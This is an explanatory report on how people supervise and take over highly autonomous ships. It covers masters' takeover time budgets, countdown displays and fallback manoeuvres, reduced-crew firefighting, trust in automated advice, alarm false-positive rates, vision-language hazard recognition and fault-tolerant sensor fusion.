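Large ships already have a routine for bringing in someone who has not been following events, in which the officer of the watch calls the master. Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (2025), point out that an ordinary crewed ship is in a sense autonomous from the master's point of view, because it runs without the master until somebody calls. They surveyed 47 masters online, of whom 38 had been called to the bridge in an emergency, about 11 times each on average.

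The masters estimated how long they took to reach the bridge and understand the situation well enough to make decisions. Their average was 2.9 minutes for emergencies and 6.1 for routine calls. They then described two particular calls, although not everyone answered every question:

| | Most recent emergency call | Most stressful call |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to reach the bridge and understand | 3.2 minutes | 3.1 minutes |
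| Average time budget | 10.3 minutes | 8.1 minutes |

At 18 knots, a ship covers 0.3 nautical miles a minute. In the average stressful call, it would travel 0.93 nautical miles in the 3.1 minutes before the master was ready to decide. The full time budget is 8.1 minutes, or 2.43 nautical miles, which leaves 5 minutes, or 1.5 nautical miles, to decide and act. If another ship were approaching head-on at the same speed, the gap would close twice as fast, by 1.86 nautical miles before the master was ready and 4.86 over the full 8.1 minutes.

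A master can respond too late to some calls even when these averages suggest a comfortable margin. For example, if five calls had time budgets of 2, 4, 7, 12 and 15.5 minutes, the average would be 8.1 minutes, but a master who always needs 3.1 minutes would be too late for one of them. The masters' times vary as well. Nine of the 47 said they needed five minutes in an emergency, and the longest answers were up to ten. A ship at 18 knots covers 3 nautical miles in ten minutes, and a master who needs that long would miss the average deadline in stressful situations by nearly two minutes.

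Masters do not seem to respond faster in harder cases. They needed almost the same time for the most stressful calls as for the most recent ones, even though the time budget was about a fifth smaller. Wróbel and colleagues think that masters come as fast as they can and find out how urgent the problem is only when they arrive. The declared times also showed almost no correlation with experience (−0.007). Designers therefore need to know how long the slowest few per cent of people take, but a survey of 47 people cannot estimate that well because the estimate would rest on two or three answers.

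The masters also rated how well each source of information explained the situation. In the most stressful calls, 27 of 37 found the officer's handover effective, nine found it partly effective and one found it ineffective. Eighteen found the bridge's messages and alarms effective, eight found them partly effective and eleven found them ineffective. An officer can explain what has already been tried and answer questions, whereas an alarm usually reports one value or event. The comparison is slightly unfair because nobody designed those alarms to brief a newcomer on the whole situation, but a ship without an officer of the watch will need another way to do so.

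Stressful calls to masters were most often about collision avoidance, although masters must have dealt with it many times. Wróbel and colleagues suspect that officers had called too late, as happened in the MUNIN trials. Software could follow a fixed rule about when to call, but a badly chosen rule would make every call late.

Such rules have limits. For example, no master listed fire among the common reasons for being called, but it came up in survey answers about the most stressful call. Designers who ask seafarers what usually goes wrong could easily miss it.

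### From the captain's cabin to the control room

The survey's figures may be too high for remote operation in one respect, because they include the time masters take to reach the bridge, while a remote operator usually sits near the controls. Wróbel and colleagues asked for a single figure covering both the journey and the time to understand the situation, so readers cannot subtract the travel time.

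In other respects, the figures may be too low. A master knows the ship, has felt the weather all day and can look out of the window on arrival. The officer has been following the situation and can keep steering while explaining it. A remote operator may have none of these advantages, and may have to leave another ship unattended to respond.

The closest match is a ship with a small crew and an unmanned bridge, like the one Polaris and its partners are studying. Wróbel and colleagues compare this arrangement to modern engine rooms, where the duty engineer may sleep until an alarm sounds. The crew would still have to reach the bridge, and nobody would be there to brief them.

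The answers are also recollections, and people judge time poorly under stress. The survey could reach only masters who survived their emergencies, which probably leaves out some of the worst calls. Three minutes is a reasonable starting point for an experiment, but nobody should build it into a ship as a safety limit.

### A plan that runs unless someone changes it

If the automation only sounds an alarm, the operator may not respond in time. Thomas Porathe, a design researcher at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology who worked on MUNIN, argues in *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships* that the automation should always have a plan and may already be carrying it out when it calls for help. The operator can then change the plan, but the ship does not depend on a response, so a late one is less dangerous.

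Porathe uses Air France flight 447 as a warning. In 2009, ice blocked the sensors that measured the aircraft's speed, and the automatic system handed control to a relatively inexperienced pilot who struggled to make sense of the displays. The aircraft crashed into the Atlantic with 228 people aboard. Porathe's rule is that automation should never disengage and leave an unprepared person in control. He would ask operators only for decisions with a horizon of about one to ten minutes and leave split-second decisions to the software.

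The alarm would open what Porathe calls a "quickly getting into the loop" display. In his sketch of an encounter between two ships, it shows:

- an icon for the type of problem, such as another ship approaching on the port bow
- a coloured border that indicates whether the operator has to do anything
- the weather, visibility and light around the ship
- the automation's analysis of the situation and the action it is going to take
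- a countdown to that action
- other possible actions, which the operator can choose with a click.

The countdown is a simple but important addition because, unlike an ordinary alarm, it shows the operator how much time there is to think, such as 90 seconds before the ship turns to starboard. The operator can accept the turn by doing nothing, or choose a different action if, for example, they have just heard on the radio that the other ship intends to turn the same way.

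As a last resort, the operator can take manual control by pressing a button on the joystick. Porathe doubts that people who have lost their ship-handling skills could realistically steer fully manually, so even the joystick would set goals for the ship's movement. For less urgent cases, such as getting around a group of fishing boats, he prefers that operators enter a heading and speed or drag points on the planned route.

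Porathe acknowledges the serious difficulty that the display can show the right information only if the software has diagnosed the problem correctly. If the diagnosis is wrong, the operator loses time on irrelevant information, and if the software detects nothing, the display never opens. For the ship in the channel, the display might report only a drift off track and wrongly recommend slowing down. It would therefore help most with problems the designers foresaw and least with complex emergent ones. A plan that runs by default could also encourage tired operators not to check it before the countdown ends.

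The 2021 proposal relied on desk research, without interviews or user tests, because of pandemic restrictions. It also does not settle who should have the final say when the operator and the software disagree. Porathe notes that watch officers have fallen asleep or been drunk while the navigation system had enough information to show that the ship was about to run aground. Letting the software overrule the person would prevent some of these accidents, but it would also stop people from correcting the software when it is wrong. Under the MASS Code, people should be able to override the software immediately.

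### When nobody can take control in time

An override is no use when the link is down or the operator cannot respond soon enough. The automation then makes the final decision, regardless of who has authority under the rules, so the ship needs a fallback state that it can enter by itself.

Under the MUNIN plan, a ship that lost contact with its control centre would stop. Porathe now thinks the right response depends on where the ship is. In mid-ocean, with no other vessel within 30 nautical miles, it may as well continue on its course for a while and wait for the link to return. In a busy lane of the English Channel, it could check for ships coming up on its starboard quarter, leave the lane, and then anchor or hold its position while broadcasting recorded radio messages. This takes much more judgement than stopping, which is one reason researchers are testing whether vision-language models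 can choose a safe manoeuvre.

Stopping can itself create danger, as it did for the ferry in Trondheim. On 23 March 2019, the cruise ship *Viking Sky* was in a storm off the Norwegian coast with 1,373 people aboard. Low lubricating oil readings led the automation to shut down the diesel generators, which also powered the propellers. The ship blacked out and drifted towards the rocks. By Porathe's account, it was at one point about ten minutes and one ship's length from grounding, and the crew took around half an hour to restore power.

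Shutting down a generator that is short of oil is a sensible way to protect the generator, but in a storm beside a rocky shore it endangered the ship. Porathe, working from interim findings and press reports, thinks the crew should have been able to defer the shutdown and risk damaging the engines, since sheltered water was only half an hour away. A person can make that trade-off quickly once they know about it, but the system apparently did not give the crew the choice.

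A ship also needs time to reach a fallback state, which shortens the operator's deadline. If a ship is eight minutes from danger and needs six to leave the traffic lane and stop, the operator has two minutes to respond. After that, the ship has to begin its fallback manoeuvre or it will not have time to complete it. Porathe's countdown would have to end when the manoeuvre must begin.

A ship holding its position beside a busy lane still needs someone to find out what went wrong and get it moving again. That person has more time than before, provided the weather doesn't worsen and the ship has enough power to stay in place.

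## How a reduced crew and the automation work together

Once a ship has stopped safely, repairing the fault may require physical work as well as expertise. Engineers aboard a conventional cargo ship provide both, but on a highly autonomous ship, two or three people aboard, a specialist ashore and the automation may have to share the job.

### Dividing the work

Under the usual plan, the automation does continuous routine work, a small crew does the physical work and makes some decisions, and experts who are rarely needed move ashore. Massterly, for example, plans to move the technician of the *Yara Birkeland* ashore.

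Seafarers do more than their listed tasks, so assigning every task to the crew or the automation can still leave some of their work uncovered. An engineer who walks round the engine room to log temperatures also notices a damp patch under a fuel pipe, learns which valve sticks, and can carry a hose in a fire. Once sensors log the temperatures, both the rounds and the engineer look unnecessary.

Suppose six people aboard each work eight hours a day, and automation takes over 32 of their 48 hours. Two people can do the remaining 16 hours of work, but they are too few to fight a fire that still takes six.

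Automation also changes the tasks left to people and adds new ones, according to Lynch, Banks and colleagues (2022). They cite a 1973 crash at Boston's Logan airport, where the crew was busy interpreting an automated flight director instead of watching the aircraft's height, heading and speed. Their paper, *What factors may influence decision-making*, reviewed 65 papers and found that task allocation is one of seven connected factors in decisions that people and machines share, along with decision support, trust, transparency, teamwork, accountability and situation awareness.

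People aboard also find problems that nobody assigned them to look for. They discovered 87% of the near misses in an analysis that Hansa describes, though this doesn't show how many of these good sensors would have caught. The analysts also attributed 38% of the near misses to human error, so a smaller crew would remove some causes of near misses along with some of the people who notice them.

### A fire with two people aboard

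In a hypothetical example, a small cargo ship is sailing at night with a master and a mate aboard. A chief engineer ashore looks after this ship and two others. A fuel pipe in the engine room cracks and sprays fuel onto a hot exhaust.

Like Christiansen's chief engineers, someone working nearby might have smelled the leak before it caught fire. Here, the first warning is the fire alarm.

| Job | Automation | Engineer ashore | Master and mate |
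|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the fire | Heat and smoke detectors raise the alarm | Sees the same alarm | May see or smell smoke |
| Diagnose it | Identifies the compartment | Sees that fuel pressure fell before the temperature rose | Check for hot doors and spreading smoke |
| Decide whether to stop the engine | May recommend it or do it automatically | Advises on the machinery | The master decides |
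| Cut off fuel and air | Closes powered valves and vents | Can send the same commands while the link works | Close any that have jammed |
| Put out the fire | Can release a fixed extinguishing system, if designed to | May be able to do the same | Check that nobody is inside, and cool the surrounding walls |
| Repair the damage | Reports which systems still work | Explains what to do | Do the work |

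The engineer knows most about the machinery, but the master has the authority because, under the MASS Code, the master must be aboard whenever anyone is. They need each other's knowledge to decide, for example, whether to stop the engine. Stopping it removes a source of fuel and heat but could wreck the ship if there are rocks nearby. The engineer can estimate how long the engine might keep running, and the master can judge how long the ship needs it.

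A reduced crew and its automation are weakest at physical tasks. If a vent jams open, nobody can close it from shore. Crews normally enter a smoke-filled space in pairs with support outside, but if both members of a two-person crew went in, they would have no support and the bridge would be empty. The automation could steer, provided that the fire has not cut its power. With so few people aboard, the master can quickly account for everyone before releasing fire-extinguishing gas, which would suffocate anyone inside.

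Wróbel, Montewka and Kujala (2017), in *Towards the assessment of potential impact*, examined 100 accident reports and asked whether each accident would have happened without a crew. They expected crewless ships to have fewer navigational accidents, but fires and structural failures to have much more serious consequences. Hansa reports less favourable findings on collisions and groundings, but similar ones on the danger of fire. In almost half of the near misses involving fire or flooding, the analysts thought an unmanned ship would have been less likely to prevent an accident.

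These judgements concern ships with nobody aboard. Two people could do at least some of what an unmanned ship has nobody to do, but the reason for the concern still applies. In *Towards the Development of a Risk Model for Unmanned Vessels*, Wróbel, Krata and Montewka point out that whether a ship survives an accident without a crew depends on whether its designers anticipated that accident, and possibly on systems that people ashore can operate.

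### The Artificial Chief Engineer

The British defence research agency Dstl has explored how software might take over some of a naval engineer's decisions. One product in its 18-month Intelligent Ship programme was Rolls-Royce's Artificial Chief Engineer (ACE), a concept for ships with small crews or none (Mansor, *Human-machine teaming for Artificial Chief Engineer*). ACE manages the engines, electrical power and supporting machinery. It selects which machines to run based on the mission's aims and the equipment's condition, then sends its plan to the ship's control system.

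ACE has three decision modes:

- In "information only" mode, it carries out its decision and shows the operator what it has done.
- In "veto" mode, it waits for a set period and then acts unless the operator objects.
- In "approval" mode, it acts only if the operator agrees.

If the master were too busy on the radio during the fire to answer a proposal to stop the engine, the automation would stop it in veto mode but leave it running in approval mode. Which outcome is better depends on how close the ship is to rocks, so using a single mode for every situation would be a poor choice.

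Rolls-Royce tested ACE on a simulated 8,000-tonne destroyer with a gas turbine, four diesel generators and two electric propulsion motors. The scenarios included entering a contested area, hunting submarines and controlling damage. The company consulted experienced Royal Navy officers working at Dstl, along with current and former navy personnel. They tried the software, answered survey questions, and discussed a walkthrough of a marine engineering officer's tasks.

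In information-only mode, users found most of ACE's decisions logical and the display clear, and they stressed the importance of knowing the mission context. In the other two modes, they said they had too little information to veto or approve a plan and could not interpret it quickly, although the interface was the same except for the added buttons. Mansor concludes that a lower level of autonomy may require more information, which makes sense because an operator who has to approve a plan must judge it before it takes effect. She also suggests that people may examine a decision more critically when they have final authority.

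Advisers added that trust might take time to develop, as it does between people. The scenarios lasted about 15 minutes on average, which left little time to test this. There were too few participants to draw statistical conclusions, and the trials that connected ACE to the programme's other software ran only in information-only mode. Mansor works for Rolls-Royce, but her most useful finding is also her least favourable. The feedback shows what users thought was missing, but not whether having it would have improved their decisions.

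### Collision-avoidance advice for 19 navigators

An experiment at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden recorded both what people did with automated advice and what they thought of it. The software, Advanced Intelligent Manoeuvring (AIM) from the marine technology company Wärtsilä, suggests changes of course or speed to avoid other ships. Its "play ahead" function shows what would happen if the navigator followed a suggestion and the other ships held their course and speed. The navigator decides whether to follow the suggestion.

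Weber, Aylward and colleagues (2022) report the ships' movements in *Operationalizing COLREGs in SMART ship navigation*, and Aylward, Weber and colleagues (2022) analyse the interviews in *Navigators’ views of a collision avoidance decision support system for maritime navigation*. All 19 participants were Swedish men, seven of them fourth-year students, and none had a negative attitude to decision support at the start.

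Three participants at a time sailed ships in the same simulated traffic, each from a separate bridge. The three scenarios, set near Anholt, Fehmarn and Halland, combined crossing, overtaking and head-on encounters in good visibility without wind or current. Each run lasted about 25 minutes. Every participant sailed both with and without advice, but never both ways in the same scenario. Before each run, participants wrote down what they planned to do and what they expected the other ships to do. If the run included AIM, the instructor switched it on only after they had done this.

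In 40 of 55 cases (73%), the manoeuvre participants initially planned strongly or moderately matched the main suggestion from the software, AIM. A moderate match usually meant the same manoeuvre, but later and with a bigger turn. Across runs with and without advice, 51 of the 58 manoeuvres participants made (88%) strongly or moderately matched their plans.

Weber and colleagues compared the plans, the suggestions and the ships' tracks to find out whether AIM had changed anyone's behaviour, and watched recordings of the unclear cases. They judged that AIM had likely influenced behaviour in 11 of the 29 cases and had not in 16. The other two were inconclusive.

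The advice therefore may have changed behaviour in more than a third of cases, but this figure is uncertain. Some participants might have made the same change without advice as the traffic developed, and there is no comparable count from the runs without AIM. The categories are also puzzling, because participants whose plans already matched AIM's belonged in the inconclusive group, but that group has only two cases even though most plans matched. The count also doesn't show whether the changes made the ships safer.

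In one scenario, AIM gave two ships suggestions that were each sensible but conflicted with each other. The ships were approaching head-on, 12 nautical miles apart. AIM's main suggestion for one was to turn to port to stay clear of a slower ship and the land. It suggested that the other turn to starboard, as the collision regulations require in a head-on encounter. Both turns lead towards the same side, so following both suggestions could have created a new crossing situation. AIM calculated each suggestion as if the other ships would hold their course.

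In the interviews, participants called AIM a "buddy", a "co-pilot" and a "thought checker". They particularly valued the play-ahead function, and most said they would like to use AIM at sea. They also called it blunt, because it did not consider how other ships would affect each other. Some mistook a full-circle emergency turn for an ordinary option. Many worried that officers would become complacent or lose skills.

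Participants' opinion of the system depended heavily on the first few minutes. They tended to dismiss it, and sometimes called it dangerous, if an early suggestion contradicted their plan, but were more tolerant of later mismatches if the early suggestions matched. Early agreement is a poor basis for judging advice, because a system whose suggestions match an officer's plan in an easy encounter may still be wrong in the next one.

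### Relying on automation the right amount

Calibrated trust is reliance that matches what the system can do under the present conditions. If a system gives good advice in 95 of 100 encounters and an officer alone would choose well in 90, always following the advice would lead to five bad choices and always ignoring it would lead to ten. An officer who corrects three of the five bad suggestions but wrongly overrides one good one would make three bad choices.

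Over-reliance mainly makes people worse at recognizing problems, because they stop looking for evidence that the automation is wrong, as with the officers who watched Chan's autopilot follow a drifting compass. A person who does notice a problem may still accept the automation's diagnosis too readily. Under-reliance wastes time. In the fire, a master who distrusts the detectors might send the mate to look before closing the vents. Checking too much can also leave a small crew too busy to notice a second problem.

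The review by Lynch and colleagues describes air traffic controllers who under-relied on automation, rejecting 25% of a system's suggestions even though these matched their own strategies. The review also cites findings that people with little self-confidence, often novices, tend to rely more on automation. On a ship with two people aboard, the less experienced one may therefore be less likely to catch the software's mistakes.

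Five of the 11 people Lynch interviewed for her thesis had never operated an uncrewed ship. She sorted all 11 interviewees' remarks about trust by subject and by whether they were favourable. Sixty-four percent of the remarks about technical conditions, such as faults, lost links and inaccurate positions, were negative. Remarks that drew on experience and training were the most favourable, with 49% positive and 36% negative. One operator lost much of their trust after thruster and communication faults kept recurring at random without explanation.

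This distrust may have been justified, since a thruster that fails at random deserves little trust. Lynch recommends teaching operators the limits of each system, giving them practice in realistic conditions, and explaining faults afterwards. Explanations could help an operator judge whether a fault affects one sensor or everything on the screen.

People's stated trust can be a poor guide to their behavior. Lynch cites a 2024 experiment by Palbar Misas and colleagues in which most of the navigation students said they trusted their systems only slightly. They still took eight minutes on average to stop trusting a faulty one. At 10 knots, a ship travels 1.3 nautical miles in that time. She also cites research on remotely operated aircraft in which training people to calibrate their trust reduced the effect of failures on that trust but did not help them detect failures.

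### What seafarers say

The largest recent study of seafarers' opinions comes from Asbjørn Lein Aalberg and Trond Kongsvik at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. They analysed written comments from 1,009 captains and mates on Norwegian ships and identified 12 concerns, according to Norwegian SciTech News' *Here’s why seafarers have little confidence in autonomous ships*. These can be grouped as follows:

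- Equipment: its reliability, backup systems, performance in bad weather and traffic, and ease of use, including training.
- Control: human supervision in general, and the ability to override the automation.
- People: their continued presence, the size of the crew, and their skills and alertness.
- Work: who will do important tasks such as maintenance, and how the ship will handle emergencies.
- Introduction: gradual trials with people aboard and independent safety assessment.

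Several comments describe the problem shown in the fire example. One respondent asked who would evacuate the passengers, and another wrote, "We already have too little staffing to handle a crisis situation." Aalberg had not expected so many to worry most about losing their own skills. Their concerns apply to ferries already planned. Norway's roads authority required the new ferries due on the Lavik–Oppedal crossing from autumn 2026 to run with minimal human intervention.

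Captains and mates may be more critical because they have jobs to protect, but they also know the work that a designer might leave out. Their comments are most useful as a list of things to test. An earlier survey by Aalberg, also covered by Norwegian SciTech News, found that bridge officers rely on the advanced autopilots they already have, yet strongly doubt that autonomous ships will improve safety. An officer who is sceptical about future ships may therefore still not check today's autopilot carefully.

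*Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak et al., 2026), a smaller Belgian survey, found more favourable attitudes to AI advice. Seafarers and nautical students saw still images of two encounters, one simple and one crowded, with and without advice from a "maritime assistant". Of the 166 people who opened the survey, 66 completed it, and about half of those were captains or officers of the watch.

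On a five-point scale, respondents typically disagreed with statements that the assistant was deceptive or suspicious (median 2) but were neutral about statements expressing trust (median 3). Trust did not differ significantly between the two encounters, or by age or experience. In their comments, respondents praised the assistant for saving time and giving young officers confidence, but also warned about faulty sensors, over-reliance and junior officers never learning to judge traffic themselves.

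Respondents typically disagreed that the assistant had changed what they intended to do. This is weak evidence of healthy independence, because the assistant was always right and most respondents had already judged the situation correctly, so they had little reason to change. The survey also recorded only what people said they would do in response to a picture, with no moving ship or deadline. To test calibration, Jirak and colleagues would have needed to include some bad advice and see who rejected it.

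### Behaviour that an observer can check

In one experiment that Lynch and colleagues review, participants who were told that they and the machine were a team reported more trust and cohesion but performed no better. Formal team-building, such as clarifying roles and goals, did improve performance.

Lynch therefore developed a set of behaviour markers, specific actions that an observer can look for during training or design tests. She began with 79 behaviours from checklists for human teams in fields such as shipping, aviation and surgery. About two-thirds also suited a person working with a machine, some after rewording. About half suited the machine, though none of the leadership behaviours did. She added others, mostly about trust, such as evaluating a recommendation before accepting or rejecting it.

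Several of these markers would be easy to check in the engine-room fire. When the engineer ashore asks the mate to close a valve, the mate should repeat the instruction, close the valve and report that it is closed. The master should compare the fire alarm with another source if time allows. If the master stops answering prompts, the software should detect the overload and offer to take back the steering.

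Two specialists with experience of operating uncrewed ships reviewed the markers. Their review supports the choice of behaviours, but it can't show that teams with high scores handle emergencies better. A fire drill with two people aboard and an engineer ashore could test this by recording the markers and how long the team takes to shut off the fuel and air. The drill could then be repeated with a jammed vent or a broken link.

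## Uncertainty about the ship, its surroundings and the automation

Organisers can include a jammed vent in a fire drill because they know it is jammed, but in a real fire the master may know only that a sensor shows the vent as open. Either the vent is jammed or the sensor has failed, and sending the mate towards the smoke makes sense only if the vent is jammed.

On a highly autonomous ship, this kind of uncertainty comes mainly from the ship's condition, the environment, the intentions of other ships, and the reliability of the automation.

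### What the supervisor may not know

Uncertainty about the ship's condition mainly causes misdiagnosis, because the same symptom can come from a broken machine, a broken sensor or a control in an unexpected mode. Palbar Misas and colleagues cite the 2017 collision between the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* and a tanker near Singapore. The crew believed they had lost steering, and then mishandled the controls while transferring control. A crew needs the emergency steering gear if the rudder has failed, but needs to find the right station if they have lost track of which one is steering. Confusing the two problems wastes the time available.

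The environment mainly delays recognition of problems. Wind and current push a ship off its track all the time, so the first few metres of drift from a weakening thruster look like ordinary drift. The supervisor may notice the fault only when the wind drops and the ship keeps drifting.

Uncertainty about other ships' intentions mainly affects the decision to intervene. Radar shows where another ship is and how it is moving, but not whether its officer has seen the autonomous ship. If the other ship is required to give way and is still holding its course at 3 nautical miles, it may be about to turn. Intervening now may turn the autonomous ship into its path, but waiting may leave too little room to avoid it.

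An officer on a crewed ship that meets an autonomous one also has trouble knowing what the other ship will do. *Safety and efficiency of human-MASS interactions* (Song, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2024) reviews 105 studies, some of which stress that autonomous ships will influence how crewed ships behave and that the two need to communicate early. Some of the 76 industry specialists whom Palbar Misas and colleagues interviewed in 2024 suggested special lights or shapes for autonomous vessels. These would show an officer that an approaching ship is autonomous, but not what it is about to do.

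Doubt about the automation can affect all three steps, because the supervisor relies on it to judge the ship and its surroundings. When a display shows no danger, the supervisor cannot tell from it whether the water is clear or the software has missed a boat.

### When most alarms are false

An alarm should reduce uncertainty, but how much it does so depends on how rare real problems are. The numbers in this example are invented. A ship runs for 10,000 hours, or about 14 months without a break, and has 10 real problems in that time. Its alarm system detects 95% of them, which is 9.5 on average. It also gives one false alarm per 100 hours, which makes 100. The share of alarms that are real is

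9.5 / (9.5 + 100) ≈ 0.09

One false alarm every four days sounds like a good system, yet only about 9% of its alarms are real.

After a year with this system, a supervisor will expect alarms to be false, and will usually be right. They may therefore finish another task before responding, or check one display instead of three. These shortcuts are sensible on most days, but they use up the time budget when the problem is real. The expectation also affects diagnosis, because a recurring sensor fault becomes the first explanation to come to mind.

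The designer can change the threshold at which the alarm sounds. Here are two invented alternatives for the same 10,000 hours:

| Threshold | Real problems detected, out of 10 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| More sensitive | 9.9 | 500 | 2% |
| Original | 9.5 | 100 | 9% |
| Less sensitive | 8.0 | 10 | 44% |

The more sensitive setting detects 0.4 more problems but adds 400 false alarms, or 1,000 false alarms for each extra problem detected. The less sensitive setting removes 90 false alarms but misses 1.5 more problems.

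The safest setting also depends on how people respond to alarms. Suppose supervisors respond in time to 70% of real alarms at the original setting and 95% at the less sensitive one. They would deal with about 6.7 problems at the original setting and 7.6 at the less sensitive one, which would therefore protect the ship better despite detecting fewer problems. If they responded in time to 90% at the original setting, they would deal with about 8.6, and that setting would be better. Designers therefore need to know how people respond after months of false alarms, which a short simulator trial can't show. They also shouldn't use the same threshold for every alarm, because missing a warm bearing does far less harm than missing a grounding.

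Removing the causes of unnecessary alarms is often better than moving the threshold. Lloyd's Register's *Effective alarm management in the maritime industry* (2026) analysed more than 40 million alarm events from 11 ships and found that alarms routinely exceeded what people could handle and eroded their trust. Fewer than half the ships met a target of 30 alarms an hour used by industries ashore, according to The Maritime Executive (2026). On one cruise ship, a pilot project cut alerts by almost 50% in six months. Engineers did this by correcting valve installations, replacing faulty sensors and tuning existing systems, according to the trade publication Riviera. Many of the alarms in these data may have been accurate but unimportant, so the figures are better evidence of overload than of false alarms.

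### Recognising hazards that nobody programmed

Conventional collision avoidance software works from positions and movements. It can steer around a buoy, but it does not recognise that a flag on the buoy warns of divers below. *Foundation models on the bridge* tests whether a vision-language model, an AI model that interprets both images and text, can recognise such hazards and choose a safe manoeuvre while a person regains awareness of the situation.

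The researchers' system works as follows:

1. After an alert, it takes one picture from the vessel's forward camera.
2. Software identifies the water in the picture and draws up to 15 short, straight paths that keep a margin from everything else.
3. The model receives the picture with the paths numbered. It describes the hazard and picks a path, or picks zero to hold position.
4. The vessel follows the chosen path at 1 knot until the alert clears or the operator takes over with a joystick.

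The model can only choose among paths that other software has already checked. If it returns no valid answer, the vessel holds position.

The researchers tested a range of models on 40 harbour scenes: ten with a diver flag, ten with a person in the water, ten with a fire and ten with a warning sign. They used AI to add the fires and signs to real photographs. Another language model scored each description from 0 to 1, using answers written by people. Identifying the hazard counted for half the score, and its implications and the proposed action counted for the rest.

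The best average score was 0.87, from a model that took 59 seconds. A faster one scored 0.83 in under six seconds, which makes it the better choice when time is short. Scores varied widely between hazards, and the models did best on fires, which an operator would be least likely to overlook. About 64% of the answers on diver flags fell in the lowest-scoring quarter of all answers, compared with 30% for people in the water, 12% for signs and 1% for fires.

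Some of the poor answers included sensible advice, such as to slow down and keep clear, but did not identify the flag. An operator who reads such advice may not realise that the model has missed the divers.

Choosing a path was harder than describing the scene. At least 11 people judged which paths were acceptable in each scene. The best model, taking the majority of three answers, chose an acceptable path in 68% of scenes, with a delay of about 16 seconds. Always holding position would have been acceptable in 45% of scenes, and always taking the path furthest to starboard in 50%. There were only 40 scenes, so the margins of error for these figures overlap.

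The researchers simulated what would happen next in the ten fire scenes. After a minute of movement, the vessel was on average 3.5 metres further from the fire if it followed the model's choice and 4.3 metres closer if it kept its course. That minute excludes the time the model took to choose.

The live trial, with five people ashore, showed that the whole chain can work on the water. All five at least partly identified the hazard, a diver flag, and steered safely to a dock, although three had never driven a boat. But the trial left out the hardest parts of a handover. The researchers raised the alert by hand and brought each participant to the controls only after the model had chosen a path and the vessel had started to move. Participants already knew they would have to take over and head for the nearest dock, so they did not have to decide whether to intervene. The model took about 30 seconds,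 longer than the entire 20-second version of the Trondheim ferry problem.

In normal service, software would have to raise the alert. The researchers tested a monitor that compares a description of each new image with descriptions of 1,000 ordinary scenes. It flagged all ten artificial hazards and about 4% of 100 ordinary images. The monitor can check an image every one or two seconds. Even at the slower rate, it would wrongly flag about 72 images an hour. Consecutive images are similar, so these flags would probably merge into fewer alarms, but a supervisor of several ships could still get far too many. Requiring several flagged images in a row would reduce false alarms but delay real warnings.

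The study used one forward camera in one harbour and did not include darkness, glare or spray. Its models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well be faster and better at spotting flags.

### When the sensors disagree near a berth

A vision-language model can interpret an unfamiliar scene, but it cannot be used to check the ship's satellite position from one picture. Software can do this by comparing sensors with one another, which engineers call sensor fusion. *Risk-Aware Fault-Tolerant Multisensor Fusion for Human–Machine Decision Support in Autonomous Navigation* (Kondratyev, Khekert and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this method on a workboat with 24 channels of data, including satellite positioning, radar, laser ranging, cameras and mooring-line tension.

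Their software gives each sensor a trust score, γ, between 0 and 1. The score depends on factors such as delay, noise and agreement with other sensors. The software then adjusts the sensor's assumed error:

R_eff = R₀ / γ²

where R₀ is the normal variance of the sensor's error and R_eff is the variance the software uses. A sensor with a score of 0.5 counts as having four times its normal variance, so it has less influence on the estimated position. There is a cap on this adjustment. The software excludes a sensor that keeps failing its checks, and readmits it only after a run of good readings.

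The software also calculates how wrong its position might be. If a boat seems to be 3 metres from the quay but the estimate could be 4 metres out, the apparent gap is no reassurance. How much the automation may do therefore depends on both the apparent danger and the quality of the data:

| | Good data | Poor data |
|---|---|---|
| Low apparent danger | The automation acts under supervision | The automation has less authority |
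| High apparent danger | The automation takes protective action, such as slowing down | The system asks for manual takeover and holds position or makes a low-risk manoeuvre |

The bottom right cell is the difficult case because an operator ashore would take over at a dangerous moment with the same poor data as the automation, while someone aboard can look over the side.

Over five days in June 2026, the researchers made 40 runs covering a narrow channel, the approach to a berth, docking and mooring. They introduced faults, such as a blocked camera, a lost satellite signal or a delayed radar, in 16 runs, and combined faults in four of these. The software detected all 16 cases, after 3.2 seconds on average, and sensors recovered in a controlled way in 6.3 seconds. These times are approximate because the log was coarse.

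Typical position error (root mean square) was 4 centimetres without faults, 36 with one fault and 60 with combined faults. All the runs with faults took place in bad weather and all the others in calm or moderate weather, so the faults alone may not explain the difference. During one loss of satellite signal, the boat was 1.66 metres from its estimated position, further than the software had calculated was possible. This was within the 2-metre limit for the channel, but it shows that the software can underestimate its position error. In one docking run with combined faults, the system aborted at five decision points in a row. This was cautious, but it left the boat without the function during docking.

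The software raised no false alarms in 416 records without an active fault. This is encouraging, but faults were active in 64 of the 480 records, or 13%, far more often than on an ordinary voyage. If a detector caught 95% of faults and gave a false alarm in 1% of fault-free records, about 94% of its alarms in these trials would be real. If only one record in 1,000 contained a fault, about 9% of its alarms would be real, as in the earlier example.

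The log also contains 16 operator events, all from two research operators. They took 2.6 to 7.4 seconds to respond, with an average of 4.8. They accepted 14 of the 16 recommendations, including two to take manual control during combined faults, and overrode the other two without taking over. The researchers recorded no unsafe action by the automation and no unnecessary takeover.

These records show that the transfers could work with two people who were part of the research. Kondratyev and colleagues did not measure workload, trust, awareness of the current mode, understanding of the transfers or the usability of the interface. They also did not replay the same faults with a fixed division of authority, so the study cannot show that changing the division as data quality changes is safer than keeping it fixed. A response within five seconds may reflect a good grasp of the problem or a habit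 of accepting the recommendation.

### Missing, conflicting and falsified data

The faults in that study did not include deliberate deception. For a supervisor, a false reading can be much worse than no reading:

- If data are missing, the supervisor can see what they do not know, provided that the display shows a gap instead of the last value or a zero.
- If data conflict, for example because radar and satellite positions differ by 200 metres, the supervisor knows that something is wrong but not which source to believe.
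- If someone has falsified the data, there may be no gap and no conflict, so the supervisor may have no reason to look further.

The specialists interviewed by Palbar Misas and colleagues mentioned jamming and spoofing of satellite navigation more often than any other cyber incidents. Jamming blocks the signal, so the position goes missing, while spoofing replaces the signal with a false one, so the receiver still reports a position, but the wrong one.

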